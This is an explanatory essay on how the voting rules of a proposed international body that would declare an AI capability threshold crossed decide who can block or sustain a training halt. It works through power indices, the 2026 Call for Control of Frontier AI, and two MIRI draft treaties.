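# Who can block an AI halt: voting power and veto players in bodies that would declare a capability threshold crossed

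## What a trigger body decides and how its voting rule is described

Under a capability-triggered halt, companies may keep training more and more powerful AI models until one reaches an agreed level of ability, called the capability threshold, and must then stop. The threshold might be the ability to carry out AI research with hardly any human help. Training is the long computation, in large data centres, through which a model acquires its abilities, and frontier training is the training of the most capable models. Unlike a moratorium, which stops work on a fixed date whatever the models can do, a capability-triggered halt never starts if no model reaches the threshold.

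The condition makes the idea easier to accept for people who do not want to stop now. Business Standard, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They want governments to be able to "buy time" if AI systems start improving their successors faster than institutions can follow, but they did not call for a pause. They favor a joint decision because a company that slows down alone lets its rivals move ahead.

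Someone has to decide, on behalf of everyone, whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. A trigger body is an international body with the authority to declare that one has, and its declaration is called a finding. No trigger body exists as of December 2026. If governments create one that decides by vote, its voting rule will determine which of them can block a finding.

### Three decisions inside one halt

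A halt involves three decisions, and a treaty could hand them to different people under different rules.

Evaluators would supply most of the evidence for the finding by testing the model, but someone still has to judge whether the test scores amount to the ability that the treaty describes. Competent people can disagree about that even when they have nothing to gain from the answer.

Whether training must stop is a separate question from whether a model has crossed the threshold. Arguments about stopping concern the consequences of a halt and its scope, meaning which kinds of training count and whether every developer has to stop or only the one whose model crossed the threshold. A government could accept that the threshold was crossed and still think that a halt would do more harm than good.

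Before training can resume, somebody has to judge that safeguards have caught up or that the alarm was false. This is probably the hardest of the three judgements to make on evidence. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that its developers can now control it.

A treaty may require training to stop automatically once the trigger body finds that a model has crossed the threshold. This is quick, and it denies governments a second opportunity to back out. But because the vote on the evidence is then the only chance to stop the halt, a government that believes the evidence but fears the halt has a motive to vote that no model has crossed the threshold. Voting separately on the finding and the halt removes some of that pressure, but it gives opponents two chances to block a halt, and different governments may object at each vote.

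### The September 2026 Call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at United Nations headquarters in New York. The signatories want companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to look into founding an institution that would write common standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to the Turkish outlet Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres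 welcomed the initiative the same day and urged member states to explore such an institution, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

To "convene" is to call a meeting, which can end without anyone stopping anything. The Call does not provide for a halt or a procedure for resuming training. It does not specify who would establish that a model has crossed a threshold, although someone must do so before the states can meet about it. The institution would be a trigger body only if governments gave it the authority to make that declaration. The text also has no voting rule or list of voting members. The Hindustan Times (2026) adds that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no technical thresholds, all of which governments would have to negotiate.

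Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the number of countries as 20, which matches the list of names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. Many of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, but Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, and neither did Britain and France, as the Hindustan Times noted.

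Nine more countries had signed by the end of October, but the United States and China had not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The newspaper puts the original number at 21 countries, which is right only if the European Union is counted as a country. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting about the Call on 28 October, as the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană reported in *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), but their attendance doesn't mean they had all signed.

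It is unclear whether France has signed the Call. It was not among the first signatories, and The Independent Singapore does not name the nine countries that joined later. On 9 November, France, Britain and Japan signed a different document, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the text published on the Government of the Netherlands website. The declaration lists the Call among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation, which suggests sympathy with the Call, but signing the declaration does not make a country a signatory of the Call.

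In the Paris text, developers of frontier models also commit to mechanisms that can shut down the operations of models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The nine companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If they keep that commitment, they will have a practical means of stopping. But the declaration leaves the developers in control of those mechanisms, and the Government of the Netherlands' text provides for no international body that could order them to use them.

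The 28 October meeting produced smaller steps. According to The Independent Singapore, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, described a possible pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on how aviation learns from near misses. Experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* in the Romanian outlet Cotidianul.

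Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while AI companies carry on, as the Swiss financial site cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the EU and the US government enforce the laws they already have. His point about time is strong, since training continues as long as no agreement exists. But enforcing existing law would not by itself give governments a common procedure for deciding that a threshold has been crossed.

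The United States and China have set up a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in The Tribune, argues that the two governments share no definition of an AI incident, so neither can be sure when to use the channel. A trigger body would face the same difficulty with the word "threshold". Even with a perfect definition, it would still need a rule for how many governments must agree that a model meets it.

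### The vocabulary of voting games

The standard way to describe a voting rule is as a simple voting game, which consists of a set of members and a list of the coalitions (groups of members) whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. The game must meet three conditions: a proposal with no yes votes fails, a proposal with everyone's yes vote passes, and an extra yes vote never makes a passing proposal fail. Each member either votes yes or does not, so in this basic version an abstention has the same effect as a no.

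The description leaves out who the members are, what they want and who their allies are. This seriously limits its use for predicting votes, but it makes the rule itself easy to examine.

Suppose four members, A, B, C and D, hold 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 of the 9 votes to pass. This is usually written as $[6; 4, 2, 2, 1]$, with the quota first and the weights after it. The terms in the table apply to this invented body, except "dictator", which requires different weights.

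| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | The number or weight of yes votes that a proposal needs | 6 of the 9 votes |
| Winning coalition | Members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal | A and B, with 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Blocking coalition | Members who can stop a proposal by withholding their yes votes | B and C, since A and D have only 5 between them |
| Veto member | A member who belongs to every winning coalition | A, since the other three have only 5 |
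| Dummy | A member whose vote never changes an outcome | D, since the others' votes never add up to exactly 5 |
| Dictator | A member whose vote alone decides every outcome | A, if A had 6 votes instead of 4 |

With 4 votes, A is a veto member who can block any proposal but needs support from B or C to pass one. With 6 votes, A is a dictator who can pass proposals alone, and the other three members become dummies.

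D holds a ninth of the votes, but its vote could change a result only if the quota or another member's weight changed. A member's share of the votes is therefore a poor guide to its influence, so researchers use the Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman indices, which measure influence from the winning coalitions.

### How the default reverses blocking

In a trigger body of 15 members with one vote each and a quota of 10, the smallest blocking coalition has six members. If six members withhold their yes votes, at most nine remain and the finding fails. If only five do, the other ten can still pass it. In general, with $n$ members and a quota of $q$, the smallest blocking coalition has $n - q + 1$ members.

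This calculation assumes that training continues by default, because there is no finding unless the body votes for one. A treaty could instead make the halt the default. For example, a panel of technical experts could issue the finding, which would stand, along with the halt, unless ten of the 15 members voted to overturn it. Six members could still block a proposal, but the proposal would now be to overturn the finding, so blocking it would keep the halt in force rather than prevent it.

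The rule for keeping the finding is the dual game of the rule for overturning it. A coalition wins in the dual game exactly when it can block in the original one, that is, when the members outside it cannot pass the proposal by themselves. If $N$ is the set of all members and $W$ the set of winning coalitions, then the winning coalitions of the dual are

$$W^{*} = \{\, S \subseteq N : N \setminus S \notin W \,\}.$$

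For 15 equal votes and a quota of 10, the dual game has a quota of 6. Taking the dual again gives a quota of $15 - 6 + 1 = 10$, which restores the original game.

A quota of six out of 15 does not lead to contradictory decisions here, because keeping the finding takes six votes and overturning it takes ten. If six members vote to keep it, at most nine are left to vote the other way. Under an ordinary rule with the same quota, six members could adopt one proposal and six others could adopt its opposite.

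The same reversal applies to resumption. The four arrangements below differ only in their default. In each, the body has 15 equal members and a proposal needs ten votes to pass.

| Arrangement | If the body takes no decision | Members needed to start or keep a halt | Members needed to prevent or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body must vote to make a finding, which brings an automatic halt | Training continues | 10 | 6 |
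| A panel's finding brings a halt unless the body overturns it | The halt stands | 6 | 10 |
| An existing halt lasts until the body lifts it | The halt continues | 6 | 10 |
| An existing halt expires unless the body renews it | Training resumes | 10 | 6 |

A treaty needs a rule for starting a halt and a rule for ending it, and the ending rule can affect whether members vote to start one. Suppose that a body has fifteen members, a finding needs ten votes, and the resulting halt lasts until ten members vote to lift it. A government that votes for the finding risks being unable to end the halt later, because any six members can keep it in place. A government that foresees this may refuse to support the finding, even on good evidence. An expiry date removes that risk, but supporters must then find ten votes again at every renewal, and six members who no longer want the halt can end it by withholding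 their votes.

The reversal is even sharper for a veto member. In the four-member body above, A alone can block any finding that needs a vote. If a finding instead stands until the members overturn it, the dual game is $[4; 4, 2, 2, 1]$, and A alone can keep a halt in force but needs B or C to end one. Under this default, a government that demanded a veto to protect its own companies would not get that protection. If its main rival also had a veto, the rival could keep those companies halted for as long as it liked.

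## How the Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman indices are calculated

A member's vote matters only when the other members have split in a way that lets it decide the outcome. Such a split is called a swing for that member, and a member with no swings is called a dummy. The Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman indices all start from a list of each member's swings. They differ in how much weight they give each swing and in what they divide the total by. Researchers call the result a priori voting power because the list depends only on the voting rule.

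A small invented trigger body is enough to compare the indices. The United States has 4 votes, China 3, the European Union 2 (it votes as one member), the United Kingdom 1 and India 1. A finding that a capability threshold has been crossed needs 6 of the 11 votes. No proposal contains these weights, but they keep the calculations small enough to check by hand.

### Counting swings: the Banzhaf index

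The four members other than the United States can vote yes or no in $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The American vote decides the outcome when the others cast between 2 and 5 yes votes. With fewer than 2, adding the 4 American votes doesn't reach the quota of 6, and with 6 or more the finding passes without them. Six combinations fall outside that range. Three have too few votes (nobody, the UK alone, India alone) and three already have enough (China and the EU with the UK, with India, or with both). The other ten are swings for the United States.

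The UK's single vote decides the outcome only if the other members in favour have exactly 5 votes. That happens with either the United States and India or China and the EU, so the UK has two swings.

If $\eta_i$ is the number of swings that member $i$ has and $n$ is the number of members, the absolute Banzhaf index $\beta'_i$ and the normalised Banzhaf index $\beta_i$ are

$$\beta'_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

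The absolute index is the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome if all combinations of the other members' votes are equally likely. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) point out in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* that this condition requires members to vote independently. Each must also be as likely to vote yes as no. The normalised index is the member's share of all the swings in the body, so the members' figures add up to 100%.

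| Member | Votes | Swings at quota 6 | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 10 | 0.625 | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| China | 3 | 6 | 0.375 | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| European Union | 2 | 6 | 0.375 | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| India | 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 7.7% | 6.7% |

China and the EU have equal power, although China has 3 votes and the EU has 2. China's third vote would give it an advantage over the EU only if some group of the other three members had exactly 3 votes, and no group does, because their weights are 4, 1 and 1. The EU can therefore complete any coalition that China can.

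The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose worked out this way of measuring power in 1946, with an assembly of nations in mind. He began with success: a powerful member should find itself on the winning side more often than a weak one. But even a dummy is on the winning side half the time, by luck, so Penrose measured how far a member's chance exceeds one half. This leads back to swings. A member gets its way whenever its vote is decisive, which happens with probability $\beta'_i$, and half the time otherwise, so its chance of success is

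$$\beta'_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \beta'_i\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta'_i .$$

That comes to about 81% for the United States and 56% for the UK.

According to Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, researchers overlooked Penrose for decades, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the method in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures. Banzhaf at first insisted that he assumed nothing about how likely any combination of votes was. Felsenthal and Machover observe that this left him no grounds for counting every combination equally, and by 1968 he was calling them equally likely. Penrose had argued that each vote could be treated as a coin toss because a representative's future votes are hard to predict. Critics object that real members have interests and allies.

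### Luxembourg, 1958 to 1972

In the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of a qualified majority vote. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other members voting in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

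*Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) lists ten swings for each of the three large countries, six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. Yet Luxembourg's allocation looked generous, since it had a quarter of Germany's votes and about one two-hundredth of its population. With a quota of 11, Luxembourg would have had six swings, as many as Belgium.

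According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), Brams and Affuso were probably the first academics to demonstrate the problem, in 1976. By then the Community had enlarged and given Luxembourg a second vote.

### Counting orders of joining: the Shapley–Shubik index

Four years before that council began work, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik warned in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias its designers never intended. They proposed their own index in the same paper.

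Suppose the members join the yes side one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. If the UK joins first, then China, then the EU, the total goes from 1 to 4 to 6, and the EU is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

There is no need to write out the orders, because each one in which a member is pivotal corresponds to a swing. If $S$ is the group that joined before member $i$, and $s$ is the number of members in it, they could have arrived in $s!$ orders, and the members who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n-s-1)!$ orders. Adding up over all of $i$'s swings gives

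$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

Five members can join a coalition in 120 orders. A swing with one or three other members accounts for six of these orders, and a swing with two others accounts for four. The United States has two swings with one other member, six with two others and two with three others, so it is pivotal in $12 + 24 + 12 = 48$ orders, or 40%. The UK has two swings, each with two other members, so it is pivotal in eight orders.

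At quota 6 the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices almost agree. But the Shapley–Shubik formula gives far more weight to swings in which nearly everyone, or hardly anyone, has already joined than to those in between. In a five-member body, a swing that makes the vote unanimous counts for 24 orders of joining, six times as many as a swing with two partners. Veto members benefit most, since even an otherwise unanimous coalition fails without them. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) puts the power of a permanent member of the UN Security Council at about 100 times that of an elected member on the Shapley–Shubik index, but only about ten times on the Banzhaf index.

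### A higher quota and Coleman's three measures

If the quota rises to 8 and the weights stay the same, the United States becomes a veto member, because the other four members have only 7 votes between them. Even though it gains a veto, its swings fall from ten to eight, and its absolute Banzhaf index falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

This is because a veto helps only with blocking. Passing a finding has become harder for everyone, including the United States, and the Banzhaf index combines the ability to block with the ability to pass. The United States' normalised index rises only from 38.5% to 40%, because the total number of swings across all members falls from 26 to 20. Someone who compared only the normalised figures could easily miss that one government had acquired a veto.

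Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, warn against using the normalised index to compare different voting rules. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the absolute index fell for all ten existing members, but Ireland's normalised index rose because Ireland lost less than most of the others.

The sociologist James Coleman separated the two abilities. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which he published in 1971, proposed three measures. If $\omega$ is the number of winning coalitions, they are

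$$A = \frac{\omega}{2^n}, \qquad P_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\omega}, \qquad I_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n - \omega}.$$

$A$ is the body's power to act, the share of all coalitions that win. $P_i$ is member $i$'s power to prevent action, the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member withdrew. $I_i$ is the member's power to initiate action, the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined.

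At quota 6, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win and 16 lose, so each member's power to prevent, power to initiate and absolute Banzhaf index are equal. At quota 8, only eight coalitions win, so the three measures differ.

| Member | Swings at quota 8 | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 40% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
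| China | 6 | 30% | 25.0% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| European Union | 2 | 10% | 8.3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 10% | 8.3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| India | 2 | 10% | 8.3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The American power to prevent action has risen from 0.625 to 1, which reveals the veto, since a member scores 1 if and only if it has one. The body's power to act has halved, from 50% to 25%. China has the same six swings as before, but its power to prevent action has doubled to 0.75. A finding can now pass without China only if all four other members vote for it.

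The EU fares worst. At quota 6 it has as much power as China, but at quota 8 it has no more than the UK or India, despite having twice their votes. A European negotiator who won a second vote and then accepted the higher quota would therefore lose all the power that vote had added.

Under any single voting rule, Coleman's two measures of a member's power rank members in the same order as the Banzhaf index, and rescaling either measure so that the members' scores add up to 100% gives exactly the normalised Banzhaf figures. Felsenthal and Machover say this led other researchers to think Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf's work, but they argue that the rescaling discards the information he added.

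The loss is serious if a treaty reverses the default, so that a panel's finding stands unless members with 8 votes overturn it. Every member has the same swings as before, because a vote that decides whether the finding falls also decides whether it stands. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik figures therefore stay the same, although the American veto now protects the halt. Coleman's two measures for members swap values. For the decision to keep the finding, the United States has a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of one third.

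### Influence or a share of a prize

A deeper disagreement concerns what voting power is. In 1998 Felsenthal, Machover and a colleague named two ideas that researchers had been mixing up. I-power is a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is a member's expected share of a fixed prize, which the winning coalition divides among its members under a bargain struck before the vote.

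Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman were measuring influence, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index began as a measure of how much of the prize each voter can expect to win. It takes a formula that Shapley devised in 1953 for what each player can expect from a cooperative game and applies it to voting. Shapley later wrote of voting bodies that "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

In a committee of three equal members, each member's vote is decisive half the time under majority rule but only a quarter of the time under unanimity, so a member's influence depends on the rule. The Shapley–Shubik index, however, is one third under both rules, because three equal members can expect equal shares of a prize whatever the quota.

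Coleman objected that most collective decisions have no prize to divide. A body decides whether to do something, and the consequences follow for everyone. His objection is especially strong for a finding that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, because the resulting halt would affect governments that voted against it and governments with no vote. In the prize model, nobody receives anything when a proposal fails, but a government that defeats a finding keeps its companies' training runs going. The model also needs binding agreements about how members will vote. Nobody can check whether members keep those agreements if the ballot is secret, and a trigger body might well vote in secret to protect its members from pressure.

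Governments could still trade votes on a finding for access to chips or exemptions from the halt. That would reintroduce bargaining but not the fixed prize, because opponents of the finding could also offer deals for votes.

So influence is the better idea here, though that doesn't quite dispose of the Shapley–Shubik index. In 1977 Straffin derived the same index as a measure of influence by changing the assumption about how people vote. Instead of tossing separate fair coins, all the members vote yes with the same probability $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The chance that a particular group of $s$ other members votes yes while the rest vote no is then

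$$\int_0^1 p^s (1-p)^{n-s-1}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight that each swing has in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

Felsenthal and Machover reject this as a measure of a priori power because it treats members as clones. Their objection is fair for most political votes, but members of a trigger body would all see the same test results, and strong results should make every member more likely to vote yes. On this reading, the Shapley–Shubik index averages over weak, mixed and strong evidence, while the Banzhaf index describes the case in which the evidence leaves every member equally likely to vote yes or no.

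The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can differ greatly. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calculates both for a body in which one member has 20% of the votes, 200 equal members share the rest, and the threshold is 50%. The large member's normalised Banzhaf index is 97.7%, and its Shapley–Shubik index is 24.9%. The large member is decisive only when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the small members vote yes. This nearly always happens under the Banzhaf assumption that each member votes independently, with equal chances of yes and no. Under the Shapley–Shubik assumption that members share one probability of voting yes, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, it happens about a quarter of the time.

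Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for bodies of this kind, citing work by Dennis Leech that found the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the influence of companies' largest shareholders. However, shareholders don't judge a common body of evidence, so Leech's result is weaker support for using the Banzhaf index for votes on whether a capability threshold has been crossed than for company votes.

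Coleman's power to prevent is the most useful index for showing who can block a finding, because it considers only the coalitions that would pass one. A member with a veto always has a value of 1. For other members, the exact value depends on the assumption that those coalitions are equally likely. None of the indices measures whether the body's findings are correct, so a dictator has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1 even if it misreads the test results.

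### Calculating the indices for large bodies

Checking every combination of votes soon becomes impossible as membership grows. The International Monetary Fund has 191 members, who can split between yes and no in about $3 \times 10^{57}$ ways.

One way round this is to count vote totals instead of combinations. To find the UK's swings in the five-member body at quota 6, write a factor $(1 + x^w)$ for each other member, where $w$ is that member's number of votes, and multiply them:

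$$(1+x^4)(1+x^3)(1+x^2)(1+x).$$

In the expanded product, the coefficient of $x^5$ is 2 because the other members can reach 5 votes in two ways, which are the UK's two swings. For a member with more votes, the number of swings is the sum of the coefficients of every power from the quota minus its votes to the quota minus 1. Brams and Affuso used such products, known as generating functions, in their 1976 work on the European Community. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a second variable to track the number of members in each combination.

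Petróczy was able to calculate exact Banzhaf indices for all 191 IMF members, at thresholds from 50% to 87%, by using a program built on binary decision diagrams, which merge equivalent partial combinations of votes. If two different sets of yes votes among the first hundred members add up to the same total, the remaining members can produce the same outcomes in both cases, so the program calculates those outcomes only once. Identical members reduce the work further. For ten members with one vote each, only the number of yes votes matters, which leaves 11 cases instead of 1,024.

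In a large body, members' weights may be a reasonable guide to their power. Penrose argued that, with a quota of half the votes, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their weights as more members join, provided no member keeps a large share of the votes. His proof was faulty and the claim has exceptions. Simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) support the claim for the Banzhaf index at a quota of 50% but not at other quotas, and for the Shapley–Shubik index at every quota below 100%. A large trigger body that required two thirds of the votes for a finding would therefore still need to calculate its members' Banzhaf indices.

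## Equal votes and the choice of threshold

If every member of a trigger body has one vote, all members have equal power, and only the quota determines how easily they can make or block a finding. In a council of 15, the size proposed in one published AI treaty, the quota can range from 8 (a simple majority) to 15 (unanimity).

### From a simple majority to unanimity

Fifteen members can form $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ coalitions. Coleman's power to act, the share of them that win, is also the chance that a proposal passes if every member votes by tossing a fair coin:

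$$A(q) = \frac{1}{2^{15}} \sum_{k=q}^{15} \binom{15}{k}.$$

| Quota | Members needed to block | Winning coalitions | Power to act | One member's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16,384 | 50% | 0.21 |
| 10 (two thirds) | 6 | 4,944 | 15.1% | 0.40 |
| 12 (four fifths) | 4 | 576 | 1.8% | 0.63 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% | 1.00 |

Raising the quota from 8 votes to 10, a 25% increase, cuts the power to act by 70%. Raising it from 10 to 12 cuts the remaining power by 88%.

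The fall is so steep because most of the ways to split 15 votes are nearly even. There are 6,435 coalitions of eight members and 5,005 of nine, and a quota of 10 makes them all lose. Beyond eight members, the number of coalitions falls by a larger proportion with each added member. There are seven ninths as many coalitions of nine as of eight, a third as many of twelve as of eleven, and a fifteenth as many of fifteen as of fourteen.

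Adding members has a similar effect even when the quota stays at two thirds. A council of 30 with a quota of 20 has a power to act of 4.9%, because the share of yes votes tends to be closer to half when there are more independent votes.

At a quota of 15, every member has a veto but almost no power to get a proposal passed, because a yes vote decides the outcome only when the other 14 members also vote yes.

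### Missed findings and false findings

Negotiators choosing between these quotas would also need to consider how often each one would lead the council to miss a real crossing of the capability threshold or to declare one that hasn't happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that each member votes yes with a probability of 80% if the model has crossed the threshold and 40% if it hasn't. The second figure is high, but it could apply when a model is close to the threshold or the tests are hard to interpret.

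| Quota | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 35.2% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 96.5% | 0.0001% |

If the model is as likely to have crossed the threshold as not, and missing a crossing is as bad as falsely declaring one, a quota of 10 is best. If missing a crossing is ten times as bad, a quota of 8 is best. Unanimity is best only if a false declaration is more than 5,000 times as bad as a missed crossing, which would be hard to justify for a dangerous technology.

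Even with better evidence, a body that requires unanimity would often fail to declare a real crossing. If each of 15 members recognised the crossing 95% of the time, all 15 would do so together only 46% of the time.

The calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently, but a misleading test or an alliance could push them all in the same direction. A high quota would then give less protection against false findings than the table suggests.

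Tests may also be better at ruling out danger than at proving it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

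The same review covers work by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. That would reverse the default, so under a two-thirds rule six unconvinced members could stop the training instead of keeping it going.

### Two councils with opposite rules on blocking

Two draft treaties from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, show how widely the choices can differ. One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts are meant to stop anyone from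 building AI that far surpasses humans at mental tasks.

Both drafts rely mainly on compute thresholds, which limit the amount of calculation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and provide for monitoring of runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

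The voting rules for the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty come from its *Article III*, except for the rule on training carve-outs (exemptions from the limits), which comes from *Article IV*. The figures for blocking and power to act assume that every member votes.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
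| Most council decisions | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Members needed to block them | 8 | 1 |
| Power to act | 50% | 25% |
| Training carve-outs | Two thirds of the council | The technical body decides, but either country can veto |
| Starting a monitored training run | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing |

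The five permanent members have guaranteed seats in the book's council but no veto. Even if they all vote together, they need three elected members to join them to block an ordinary decision and one to block a carve-out. The ten elected members could pass either without any permanent member's vote. The treaty also requires two thirds of the council for a quorum, so members can also block a decision if enough of them stay away.

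The two-thirds rule for exemptions protects the ban, because large training runs are illegal by default and six members can block an exemption. But the draft lets a simple majority raise or lower the compute thresholds. If the agency's head proposed it, eight members could raise the limit for everyone, while exempting a single medical project would take ten. Article III also reserves the two-thirds rule for appointing or recalling the agency's head and leaves "all other decisions" to a majority, which conflicts with the rule on exemptions. Negotiators would have to resolve this conflict and decide whether a simple majority should be enough to change the thresholds.

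Yudkowsky and Soares's notes to Article III describe the chemical weapons body and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents for the agency, but don't explain why it would decide by majority. One advantage of majority voting is that no country could paralyse the agency alone. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body in which countries that train no frontier models could outvote them.

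Scher and colleagues design their council with that difficulty in mind. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so an agreement needs both countries. They want decision-making power to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and they require only a few governments to agree so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They leave the choice of other council members to negotiation. MIRI's short account of the draft, *Summary* (2026), describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

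The arithmetic supports their point about speed, but only for a very small council. With two veto members, the power to act is 25%, compared with 15.1% for a 15-member council with a two-thirds rule. If the council grew and kept its consensus rule, it would soon lose the advantage its designers wanted, because its power to act would fall to 12.5% with three veto members and 3.1% with five.

Consensus does protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, as they also argue, but it lets either country prevent the council from tightening them too. This matters because a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the $10^{24}$ limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation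 at the start. The draft restricts AI research to slow this process, and the head of the technical body could lower the limits alone for 30 days in an emergency. Beyond that, a government that wanted weaker limits could refuse to lower them.

### Where the drafts come closest to a finding

Neither draft contains a vote on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Waiting until the model is trained could be too late, because governments would then have to control the use of any dangerous model as well as further training. A model that can automate AI research might also help developers get around limits on hardware.

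This is a serious objection to capability-triggered halts in general. Their supporters could set the capability threshold well below the dangerous level, but they would still need some idea of how far a model's abilities might jump during one training run. A compute threshold avoids that problem and leaves less to argue about, because counting operations requires far less judgement than interpreting test results. Deciding where to set the limit still requires judgement.

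The closest either draft comes to a finding is a pause order. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. The same body would judge the evidence, stop the training and decide when it could resume. The order would apply only to the smaller runs that the agency monitors, because larger runs would already be illegal.

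The book's treaty doesn't specify which part of the agency would issue the order. If the council did, eight members could pass or block it. If the technical staff did, governments would have no vote.

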